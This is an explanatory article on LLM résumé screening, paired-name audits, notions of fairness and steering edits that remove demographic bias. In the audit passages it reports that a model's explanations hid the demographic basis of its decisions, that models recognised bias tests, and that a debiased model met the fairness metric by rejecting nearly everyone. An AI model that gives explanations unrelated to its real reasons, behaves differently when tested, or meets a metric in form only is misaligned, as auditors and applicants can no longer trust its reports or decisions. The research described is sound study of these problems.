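# Which notion of fairness a behavior-steered model satisfies

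## Four notions of fairness and an example applicant pool

Employers and their software suppliers have begun to use large language models to screen job applications. These programs learn from a very large body of text to write replies to prompts. The prompt contains a job description and a résumé, and the reply is a score, or a yes or no on whether to interview the applicant. That reply can depend on the applicant's race or gender, which the model can infer from a name, a pronoun or the college the applicant attended. To prevent this, a developer can add an instruction to the prompt or, with access to the model's internals, edit its activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Researchers usually compute the edit from pairs of prompts that are identical except for a name or pronoun.

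In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked commercial and open models to screen candidates under different names, with an instruction against bias in every prompt. The instruction worked in simple prompts. When they added realistic detail, such as a company's name and culture statement or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by as much as 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates. They then edited four open models, which reduced the difference to under 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them.

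They reduced the swap gap, the difference in a model's score or decision rate when only the demographic cue changes. Suppose an employer adopts the edited model, finds that the swap gap is close to zero, and calls the model fair. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) supports this use of the word, since it defines a model as fair if its output stays the same for every pair of inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute. But lawyers and statisticians also judge fairness by whether a model sorts people by something that stands in for race, whether it selects one group far less often than another, and whether its scores and mistakes fall evenly across groups. A model can have a swap gap close to zero and still fail any of these tests, so the employer still has to say which sense of fairness it means.

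### The paired-résumé audit

The name test, which economists call a correspondence experiment, is older than language models. The classic example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 paper, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* In 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. Most ads got two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, the two groups of résumés did not otherwise differ on average, so the gap of 3.2 points could come only from the name. What a name conveys is a little less certain. Some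 employers may miss the hint of race, and others may read social class into the name, though Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence of that. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, later sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 2.1 points against Black names.

The method is cheaper and better controlled when a language model takes the employer's place, because each request starts afresh and a researcher can submit the same résumé under both names. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a model draft 70 questions about decisions such as job offers, loans and visas, with blanks for age, race and gender. They filled the blanks either with explicit labels or with an age and a name that suggested race and gender. They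 then recorded the probability the model gave to "yes" as its next word, which reveals differences too small to change the answer. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) stayed closer to the field experiments. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles, asked for a one-word yes or no with randomness turned off, and counted the pairs in which the two answers differed. GPT-3.5, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names, and several favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

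Audits of this kind often reach different results, at least partly because their designs differ. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models on 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The effect of a candidate's place in the list was about as large as any demographic effect measured. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reported that five mostly older models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version of a résumé, in every combination of model and recruiter role tested. But the male versions also described the applicant in words like "decisive" and the female versions in words like "empathetic". When both versions used the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns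 still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

A swap gap of zero is therefore a result about only one cue, one kind of prompt and one output. Vohra and Ravikiran likewise warn readers not to take their own null result as a fairness certificate. The employer in the example could address this limit by testing more cues, prompts and outputs. More name swaps would not help with the other notions of fairness, because a name swap holds the rest of the résumé fixed, and much of the difference between groups lies there.

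### The four notions

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. The nearest concept in European law is direct discrimination. A recruiter who interviews Emily Walsh and turns down Lakisha Washington on the same record has engaged in disparate treatment. Kline and colleagues, who say their experiment measures disparate treatment, include both employers who dislike Black applicants and employers who merely believe that Black applicants are less productive on average. Gao and colleagues argue that a screener that favors Black names violates equal treatment just as one that favors White names does. Of the four notions, disparate treatment is the one that a paired audit tests and that an edit built from name swaps is most plainly meant to address.

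Proxy discrimination can persist even when every name is removed. A proxy is a feature other than the protected trait that carries information about it, such as a college, a postcode or a dialect, and a screener that marks applicants down for the proxy may in effect be sorting them by race. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni network to anonymous résumés, either of a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or of a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory), and found that models favored the candidates from the Black institutions. Such hints are hard to remove. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) stripped names, pronouns, titles and colleges from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. It is also unclear which features should be removed.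 In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) class education and work experience as legitimate qualifications and names and addresses as proxies, but they grant that other uses might call for a different division.

An employer that discards every résumé with a gap of more than six months applies one rule to everyone. If such gaps are more common among women, the rule will select fewer women, and the employer may face a charge of disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice selects one group less often without sufficient justification. (The nearest European concept is indirect discrimination.) The usual measure is the adverse-impact ratio, the selection rate of the less selected group divided by that of the more selected group. A long-standing American rule of thumb flags ratios below four-fifths. The evidence is selection counts from an actual applicant pool, followed by an argument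 about whether the job needs the rule. Hiding names may not change the counts much. When Gaebler and colleagues gave a model the stripped applications instead of the originals, the adverse-impact ratios changed relatively little.

Calibration and error rates depend on who would have done the job well, which the other three notions don't require. A score is calibrated within groups if it means the same thing in each group. Among people given 70%, for example, about 70% turn out to be suitable, whichever group they belong to. Error-rate balance requires that suitable people be interviewed at the same rate in each group, and that unsuitable people be too. Suppose 100 suitable people apply from each of two groups, and the screener interviews 80 from one and 60 from the other. Error-rate balance fails because suitable people in the second group run twice the risk of rejection. A paired audit has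 no data on suitability, since its applicants are fictitious and never start work. Bertrand and Mullainathan list a milder form of this limit among the weaknesses of their experiment, which recorded callbacks but could not follow anyone to a job offer or a wage.

### The applicant pool

Comparing the notions requires groups of applicants that differ in more than their names, and audits remove those other differences. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, 45% of the résumés under White names and 45% of those under Black names had a gap of six months or more, because the names were assigned at random. Real groups of applicants seldom match this closely. Yu and colleagues built their 60,800 résumés from American population statistics because attaching names to résumés by hand breaks the ordinary links between a person's group, education, address and career.

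The pool below does the same thing on a very small scale, and every later section uses it. All its figures are invented for illustration.

Groups A and B each send 1,000 applicants, and an applicant's name reveals the group. The résumés differ in one other respect, whether the work history is unbroken. It is unbroken for 70% of group A and 30% of group B. In both groups, 70% of applicants with an unbroken history suit the job, compared with 20% of the rest. Group A therefore has 550 suitable applicants (490 with an unbroken history and 60 without), and group B has 350 (210 and 140). A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome in question, here suitability for the job, so the base rates are 55% for A and 35% for B.

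Work history is a realistic choice of feature. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues on employers in the United States, Britain and Germany, found that 48% of those using recruiting software filtered candidates for middle-skills jobs on gaps of more than six months. The filter applies regardless of why a gap arose, and the reasons the report lists include a difficult pregnancy, the illness of a spouse or dependent, and a move to follow a husband or wife in the military. Several of these plausibly affect one sex more than the other. According to *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in ten language models, research on gaps has concentrated on stigma and lost wages, and no known published study directly establishes whether people with gaps perform as well once hired. The 70% and 20% are therefore assumptions, and any reason to doubt them is also a reason to doubt the employer's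 use of the feature.

The unedited model gives each applicant a probability of an interview, similar to the probability of a "yes" that Tamkin and colleagues measured. It starts from 0.70 for an unbroken history and 0.20 for a broken one, then adds 0.05 for an A name and subtracts 0.05 for a B name. The starting values equal the true shares of suitable people, a favorable assumption that makes the name adjustment the model's only error.

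| Unedited model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With an unbroken work history | 700 | 300 |
| Suited to the job (base rate) | 550 (55%) | 350 (35%) |
| Interview probability with the history | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Interview probability without it | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Interviewed (interview rate) | 600 (60%) | 300 (30%) |
| Swap gap, with or without the history | 10 points in favor of A | 10 points in favor of A |

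The interview counts follow from the rows above them. In group A, 700 × 0.75 + 300 × 0.25 = 600, and in group B, 300 × 0.65 + 700 × 0.15 = 300. Putting a B name on any résumé from group A lowers its chance of an interview by 10 points, and a paired audit would detect only this drop. The two groups' interview rates differ by 30 points, and the other 20 points come from the work histories.

The arithmetic also assumes that the employer interviews applicants at random, with the probability the model gives, so someone scored at 0.65 has a 65% chance of an interview. The counts in the table are averages over many such draws. Few employers would choose this way, but the assumption keeps scores and decisions on the same scale, which a cut-off would not do. If the employer interviewed everyone above 0.50, it would interview all the applicants with an unbroken history and nobody else, and the swap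 gap in decisions would be zero even though the gap in scores is 10 points. With a cut-off of 0.70, it would interview 700 people from group A and none from group B.

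## How an edit is computed from contrasting prompts

In the example pool, an A name is worth 10 points more than a B name. In a real screener, this preference would come from billions of weights as the model reads a résumé, rather than from a line of code. A developer who wants to remove it has to find it in the activations.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers, several thousand long in most open models. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from them and adds it to the numbers already there. This running total is usually called the "residual stream", a name that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) helped popularize. The activations that developers edit are mostly the values of this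 total for each token after each layer.

An activation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a vector v in a space with one dimension per number. The edits below rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept such as gender as a direction in that space. If u is a vector of length one in that direction, the dot product v·u is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It measures how far v extends in the direction of u and is called the component of v along u.

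To find a direction, developers run two collections of inputs through the model, average the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other. The two collections are the contrast set, and the difference is the steering vector. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), some methods subtract the activations of a single pair of prompts, some average over many pairs, and some take the first principal component of the pairs' differences, which is roughly the direction that accounts for most of them.

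### Adding, projecting out, and fixing a component

Suppose the component along u averages 9 for prompts with an A name and 7 for prompts with a B name. (These numbers, like the pool's, are invented.) A developer can do three things with the direction.

The simplest is to add a multiple of the steering vector s, with a strength α that may be negative:

v′ = v + αs

If the developer adds the whole difference only to the B prompts, their average moves to the A average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this geometry and reports that steering works less well where the two collections overlap along the line between their averages. But a résumé screener normally applies the same edit to every prompt. Subtracting 1 along u from everything turns 9 and 7 into 8 and 6, which are still 2 apart. If the final score were a linear function of the activation,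 the swap gap would not change. The later layers are not linear, so the gap may change in practice, but nothing about the subtraction ensures that it will.

Some researchers do use addition to reduce bias. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), the vector is the difference between the model's activations on the real input and on its counterfactual, scaled to length one. The researchers choose the strength by testing a range of values and measuring the trait's effect and the model's accuracy at each. Addition is also a good way to test whether a direction matters. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) adds average demographic differences to the activations of a model making credit decisions, at strengths of up to 40, and counts the decisions that flip.

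Projecting the direction out removes the component altogether:

v′ = v − (v·u)u

Both averages become 0, so the two groups of prompts no longer differ along u. But 0 may be far from any value the model normally produces, as it is here, and later layers may then malfunction. This happened in preliminary tests by Karvonen and Marks, where setting the race and gender components to zero worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

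Affine concept editing avoids the problem by moving the component to a chosen value b instead:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Taking the dot product of both sides with u gives v′·u = v·u − (v·u − b) = b, because u has length one. With b = 8, every prompt's component along u becomes 8, whatever name the prompt contains. Projection is the special case b = 0.

### The algorithm Karvonen and Marks used

The contrast set came from the decision scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues. The edit was never fitted to résumés, so applying it to them tested whether the directions carry over, and it succeeded. The procedure has four steps for each trait and layer.

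1. Run both versions of the scenarios through the model and average the activations over all tokens. This gives two group means, r₊ (say, for White people) and r₋ (for Black people).
2. Subtract r₋ from r₊ and divide each entry of the result by the standard deviation of that entry, plus 0.0001 to avoid dividing by zero. Rescale to length one. The result is the direction u.
3. Compute the midpoint b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
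4. When the model reads a new prompt, replace each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, at every token and in every layer.

The division in step 2 keeps a few very large entries from dominating the direction. Karvonen and Marks found that it reduced the damage to Gemma-3's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The two Gemma-3 models still lost 1.1 and 3.7 points on MMLU, while Mistral and Gemma-2 lost less than half a point. If only one layer were edited, a later layer could recompute the applicant's race from the rest of the résumé and write it back into the stream, so it makes sense to edit every layer.

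They correct for race and gender together by subtracting both corrections from v. If the two directions are not perpendicular, each correction also slightly shifts the other component, so neither ends up exactly at its midpoint. A developer could also choose a target other than the midpoint.

Fairness is not part of any of these formulas. The same four steps would work on any two collections of text. Karvonen and Marks mention two common ways to form the collections, either from curated pairs or from a larger dataset with a label on each example. These lead to different notions of fairness for a résumé screener, though they are interchangeable for many other purposes.

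### Splitting the gap between two groups

Take a model whose score is linear, meaning a constant plus a weight for each feature of the applicant:

score = c + w₀z + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here z is 1 for an A name and 0 for a B name, and each x is another feature, worth 1 if the résumé has it and 0 if not. Now average the score within each group. The name adds w₀ to the average of group A and nothing to that of group B. Each other feature adds its weight times the share of the group that has it. Subtracting one average from the other gives

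gap in group means = w₀ + w₁ × (share of A with x₁ − share of B with x₁) + …

with one such term for every further feature. The gap is the effect of the cue plus, for each other feature, the difference in prevalence times the feature's weight. This is plain arithmetic on averages. It needs no assumption about why the groups differ, and it holds even if the features are correlated with each other.

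The unedited model of the pool has this form, with score = 0.15 + 0.10z + 0.50x, where x is an unbroken work history. That history is found in 70% of group A and 30% of group B, so

0.30 = 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.50

The same subtraction works on activations. Suppose an A name adds a vector n to the activation, and an unbroken history adds a vector k. Subtracting one collection's average activation from the other's then gives n, plus k times the difference in how common unbroken histories are in the two. So a steering vector contains the intended concept and anything else that is more common on one side of the contrast set.

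Image and text models both show this contamination. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age direction, computed from prompts like "a young woman" and "an old man", that also changes the gender of the people in the images. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which steering vectors for ten concepts were built from examples of which about 90% came from a single topic. For a method that centers activations on their overall mean, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector pointed largely along the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 means the same direction). Removing the topic component, using true topic labels, brought the score back to 0.583.

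In those cases the extra content was a mistake. In hiring, whether work history belongs in the direction depends on which notion of fairness the employer has chosen. The table shows three contrast sets from the literature applied to the pool, assuming n and k are perpendicular.

| Contrast set | What differs between the two collections | Steering vector in the pool | Gap in group means after the edit |
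|---|---|---|---|
| The same résumés with swapped names | Only the name | n | 0.20 |
| The same questions with stereotyped and neutral answers | Only the answer | Neither n nor k | 0.30, if the edit adds the vector to every prompt |
| Real résumés labeled by group | The name and everything that goes with it | n + 0.4k | 0 |

### Swapped names

When a developer puts both names on every résumé, unbroken work histories are equally common in the two collections, so their term drops out and only n remains. Fixing the component along n removes the 0.10 that the name contributed and leaves the 0.20 that comes from work histories, which is why swapped names suit disparate treatment. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) makes the same point about steering in general, that unpaired data yield a difference between class averages, while matched alternatives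 reduce confounding from content.

The edit removes only the first term if the perpendicularity assumption holds, but in a real model it can also remove part of the other terms. Suppose the model treats another feature of a résumé as evidence of race and encodes that inference along the same direction as the name. Fixing that component then also removes part of the other feature's effect. Karvonen and Marks saw something like this with college affiliations, where an edit built without any college names still reduced the bias. How much of the other terms an edit removes depends on how the model stores what it infers, which the developer doesn't control.

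### Stereotyped and neutral answers

Much of the published work on steering against bias uses contrast sets that don't swap names. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) builds its set from BBQ, a benchmark of about 58,000 multiple-choice questions that test for stereotypes. One question describes a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old who had a meeting scheduled, and asks who forgot about it, without giving enough information to tell. One prompt in the pair gives the 58-year-old as the answer, and the other gives "Not enough information". *FairSteer* uses 110 such pairs, ten from each of BBQ's categories, and averages the differences between the activations at the last token.

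The method adds the resulting vector at one middle layer to push the model toward the neutral answer, but only when a linear classifier flags the activation as biased. Across six models, accuracy on BBQ rose by 11 to 25 points with no worked examples in the prompt. Llama-3-8B went from 71.0% to 90.2%. The classifier's training data also came from BBQ, so this test favored the method. Results on other benchmarks were more mixed. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures whether a model assigns a higher likelihood to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, the stereotype score fell by less than 1.5 points in every model, from starting values of about 68 to 71.

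Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, used 300 BBQ pairs for each of eight traits, among them age, gender and race, with the two prompts in each pair differing only in the letter of the answer. They took the first principal component of the differences in activations and added it to the activations of Mistral 7B. Accuracy on BBQ rose by 12.8 points on average, compared with 8.9 for simply instructing the model to be fair. The gain was 8.3 points on CLEAR-Bias, which uses known jailbreak prompts to provoke stereotypes, and about 1 point on StereoSet, which tests for stereotyped sentences. The MMLU score fell by 3.9 points.

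The models answer benchmark questions better, but these improvements are little evidence about decisions on people, which neither team tested. Both prompts in a pair mention the same people, so whatever the 58-year-old's age contributes to the activation largely cancels in the subtraction. The steering vector captures the difference between endorsing a stereotype and declining to. In the pool, adding it to every prompt would shift A and B applicants equally and leave the gap at 0.30, at least for a linear score. With FairSteer's trigger, the gap could widen or narrow, depending on which applicants set the trigger off.

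We also have some reason to suspect that such a vector captures "cannot tell" more than fairness. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) covers models that judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. The models' failures clustered on one answer, so a vector built from successes and failures mostly encoded a preference for the other answer. One version of the vector cut accuracy on items whose correct answer was "entailment" to 44.2%. BBQ has a similar structure. The unbiased answer in FairSteer's pairs is always the neutral one, but the text settles the answer in half of BBQ's questions. When Li and colleagues removed the trigger and applied the vector in every case, Llama-3-8B's accuracy dropped to 62.2%, below that of the unedited model. A push toward "cannot tell" would explain the drop, though they did not test this.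 A screener with the same tendency might just become more reluctant to reach a judgment about anyone.

Siddique and colleagues note that contrast sets built from words like "he" and "she" might lead to different findings. Such sets would produce a different edit under the arithmetic above, aimed at the effect of the cue.

### Real texts labeled by group

The third option is to collect real résumés, label each with the applicant's group and compare the averages. Unbroken work histories are more common among group A's résumés, so the steering vector is n + 0.4k. Removing the whole difference reduces the gap in group means to zero, including the part that came from work histories.

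The best-known method of this type is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), introduced by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023). Their central result is that three conditions are equivalent: the groups have the same mean activation, no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess under the usual (convex) training losses, and every linear score has the same average in each group.

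The first and last conditions are equivalent. The average of a linear score w·v + c over a group is w·(the group's mean activation) + c, so equal mean activations give equal average scores. Conversely, each entry of v is itself a linear score, so if all linear scores have equal averages across groups, every entry does too, and the mean activations are equal.

LEACE reaches this state with one formula, which needs no iterative training:

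v′ = v − W⁺PW(v − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all activations. The matrix W rescales and rotates the centered activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P then picks out the part that correlates with the group label, W⁺ reverses W, and the subtraction removes that part from the activations. Among all edits that apply a fixed matrix and add a constant, this one equalizes the group means with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

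Affine concept editing, as Karvonen and Marks apply it, does not quite achieve this, even on its own contrast set. They compute the direction u from the scaled difference between the means, so u generally isn't parallel to the raw difference, and setting the component along u to a fixed value leaves part of the raw difference in place. This matters little for an edit meant to neutralize a cue, but the LEACE guarantee does not apply.

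Belrose and colleagues tested the method on short biographies labeled with gender and profession, using embeddings (activations that summarize a whole text) from BERT, an older language model. After erasure, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between men and women in how often it correctly identified their profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, though, the difference rose to 0.158, so equal average activations had not produced equal error rates.

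For the averages in the pool to be equal, the two terms of the decomposition must add up to zero. If work history keeps its weight of 0.50, its term is still 0.20, so the name's term must be −0.20. The edited model then scores a B applicant 0.20 higher than an A applicant with the same history. The two groups have equal interview rates, but a paired audit would find a swap gap twice the size of the original, in the other direction. The only way to equalize the averages without a swap gap is to stop using work history.

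He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. If a yes-or-no label is more common in one group than in the other, no linear score can have equal averages in both groups, differ on average between people with and without the label, and treat the groups alike among people who share the label. Their own method equalizes the group means only among people with the same label, and they describe it as the counterpart of equalized odds for activations. They worked with images, but the mathematics is the same for text. Their method also gives the developer another option, because comparing groups within each outcome is again a choice of contrast set.

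Labeled texts are harder to use with a chatbot-style model than with BERT. Karvonen and Marks point out that the older erasure methods operate on a single summary vector per text, while an edit to a modern model acts on every token, and labels for each token seldom exist. Developers can still take one activation per text. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) does this with real respondents from a 2020 American election survey, 100 who identified as White and 100 as Black, Hispanic or Asian. It computes a direction from the activations at the last token of each respondent's prompt, then adds that direction while a Llama model predicts votes. At strength 1, the predicted Democratic share rose from 58% to 65%, and at strength 4 it reached 99%. Very strong steering also made the answers less fluent, so the 99% figure may partly reflect a damaged model. The direction was labeled "race"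 but shifted political predictions for everyone, as one would expect if it also contained other differences in how the model represented the two groups.

### What a nonlinear probe can still recover

These edits act on averages or on single directions, and a trait can survive in other forms. Suppose that after an edit, all A applicants have a value of 8 along some direction, while half of the B applicants have 6 and half have 10. The averages are equal, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way would learn nothing. But a classifier that checks whether the value differs from 8 would identify every applicant's group. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, write that a nonlinear probe (a classifier trained to read a trait from activations) can readily recover the trait after linear erasure.

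Language models are also nonlinear, so their later layers could in principle recover a trait as a nonlinear probe does. But a model doesn't necessarily use a trait just because it can be recovered. A swap test measures use more directly, since it includes the effect of anything the later layers reconstruct from the name.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier will damage the activations unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. Simai and colleagues try to come closer to blocking them all with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each activation and then rebuilds it. During training, they penalize any statistical dependence between the compressed version and the trait, and supply the trait separately for the rebuilding. On the BERT biographies, this lowered gender prediction accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, while keeping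 profession accuracy at about 74%. The strongest earlier nonlinear method kept profession accuracy at 61% for the same level of erasure.

Their guarantee holds only if training reaches perfect reconstruction and perfect independence, and the trait is independent of everything else worth preserving. The applicant pool violates the last condition, because an unbroken work history is evidence that an applicant belongs to group A. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that in such a case no edit can both erase the trait completely and preserve the rest intact.

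## Disparate treatment and the swapped-name test

In the example pool, an edit that removes only the effect of the name leaves every applicant with the starting probability, which is 0.70 with an unbroken work history and 0.20 without one. The employer then interviews 550 applicants from group A instead of 600 and 350 from group B instead of 300, and the swap gap falls from 10 points to zero.

The old gap changed the outcome for particular applicants. Suppose the employer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each applicant and offers an interview if the number is below the model's score. Under the unedited model, a B applicant with an unbroken history scores 0.65 and would have scored 0.75 with an A name. If the number drawn is 0.70, this applicant is rejected because of the name. About 100 of the 1,000 B applicants draw a number between their own score and the score they would have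 had with an A name, so the name accounts for about 100 of the group's 700 rejections. The edit reduces this count to zero. Disparate treatment law concerns these 100 people rather than the groups' interview rates, which still differ by 20 points after the edit.

### What Title VII forbids

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main American statute on discrimination at work. It bars an employer from refusing to hire an individual, or otherwise discriminating, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*). In a disparate-treatment case, the difference in treatment must be intentional. Employers seldom admit to intentional discrimination, so much of the litigation is about pretext, a lawful reason offered to hide the real one. For example, an employer might say that it rejected Lakisha Washington over a gap in her work history,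 and she might answer that it interviewed Emily Walsh, who had the same gap.

The words "because of" set the causal standard. In the leading modern case, *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), employers had fired three workers for being gay or transgender. The U.S. Supreme Court applied a "but-for" test, under which a trait is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. To apply the test, the Court wrote, one should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An outcome can have several but-for causes, so an employer cannot escape liability by pointing to another one.

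The Court also stressed that the statute protects individuals, citing two older cases. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, an employer required women to pay more into its pension fund because women tend to live longer. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta*, a company refused to hire women with young children, although it favored women over men overall. The Court treated both practices as violations. Neither an accurate generalization about a group nor equal or even favorable treatment of the group as a whole is a defense.

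Intent is harder to establish when software makes the recommendation, because the law concerns the employer's intent, not the model's. According to *Bostock*, an employer who intentionally sets a rule that makes hiring depend on sex breaks the law even if it never learns the sex of a particular applicant. That reasoning fits an employer who knows that its screener's recommendations change with applicants' names. It fits less well if the employer bought the screener without knowing this, and *Bostock* did not address such a case. Once an audit finds a swap gap, the employer would find it harder to claim it didn't know.

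In 1991, Congress added a lower standard, which a plaintiff can meet by showing that race or sex was "a motivating factor", even though other factors also motivated the practice (U.S. Code, 2011). This standard does not apply to claims under Section 1981 of an older civil rights act, which also covers race discrimination. The National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock* explains that a plaintiff who relies on Section 1981 must prove but-for causation throughout the lawsuit.

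The same legal standard applies whichever group a gap favors. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in June 2025 that members of a majority group need not meet a higher standard of evidence (SCOTUSblog, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, 2025). Five federal appeals courts had required one (Jones Day, *U.S. Supreme Court Ends Heightened Evidentiary Hurdle for "Majority Group" Plaintiffs*, 2025). The ruling matters for language models because most gaps researchers find in recent models favor Black and female candidates.

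### The argument from a zero swap gap

The swapped-name audit is almost a literal but-for test. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of modern causal analysis, supported his causal account of discrimination with similar language from an American court case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, as Phenomenal World (2019) recounts. The question in that case was whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been equal. An auditor can rerun a language model's decision to answer that question, which isn't possible with a human employer.

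An employer that measures a swap gap of zero might therefore reason as follows.

1. Swapping the name changes the applicant's apparent race or sex and nothing else that bears on the decision.
2. The prompts in the test represent the prompts in use.
3. If the outputs are equal, the model does not use the trait.

It would follow that the model treats nobody differently because of race or sex. The claim about prompts is the easiest to check.

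### Test prompts and real prompts

Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias fail in realistic prompts. They took 111 real résumés from the information-technology category, used names to signal race and gender, and tried four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the gap between Black and White candidates stayed below 2 points in all four open models. When they added Meta's name, location and culture statement, the gap rose to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

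An employer could hardly have predicted when these gaps would appear. The gap disappeared when the commercial models reasoned step by step before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the models favored Black and female candidates because Meta's culture statement praises diversity, but the preference stayed about the same size after they deleted that language.

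An auditor who read only the models' explanations would have missed the difference in treatment. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal on 63 résumés, and its written reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them. If a human recruiter had done this, a lawyer would call the stated reasons pretext, but the model's reasoning may just be a plausible story that had little to do with the decision.

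The edit held up much better than the instructions across the same prompts, keeping every gap below 2.5 points. In settings that were already unbiased, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%. The prompts were more realistic than those in most audits, but they generally lacked a detailed job description, which nearly every real screener would see. This omission may matter, because *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of a job posting triggers bias in open models, with assertive or cooperative vocabulary affecting gender bias and inclusive or culturally coded language affecting racial bias.

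An edit may also fail to carry over to a new prompt. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B on invented university and job applications. Gemma favored White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino applicants. For each set of qualifications, they measured the spread in the model's decisions across names from four groups, then averaged over all sets to get a bias score from 0 to 50.

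Nguyen and Tan located the model's representation of race with distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace (a set of directions, here 500) rather than averaging contrasting prompts. Training adjusts the subspace until copying its contents from one applicant's run into another's has the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. In Gemma, the two effects matched in up to 85% of cases. Nguyen and Tan then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. Gemma's bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 for admissions and, with a second subspace, from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring.

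The admissions subspace also reduced bias in a hiring test, from 7.3 to 2.7. But it failed when the admissions profile was a bulleted list instead of a sentence. The bias score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but only because Gemma's acceptance rate dropped from 41% to 4%. A screener that rejects everyone has a swap gap of zero, so an audit should always report the overall acceptance rate too. Some written instructions had the same effect. When instructed that affirmative action should have no bearing on the decision, Gemma rejected every applicant, which gave it a bias score of 0. A plain instruction not to discriminate raised its hiring bias score from 8.6 to 20.3.

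It is unclear why Karvonen and Marks had more success with transfer. They edited every token and layer of models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token, at one layer, of much smaller models. Any of these differences could be the reason. An employer that checks an edit with one template shouldn't assume it works with another.

Models may also recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what each had been for. When a request had ranked four copies of one application under different names, the models volunteered 89% of the time that it was a test of fairness or bias. When the candidates' qualifications also differed, they said so only 2% of the time. The audit found no significant bias in either version, so recognition does not seem to have concealed any. Tests that resemble ordinary work are still safer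 to rely on.

### Where the recent gaps come from

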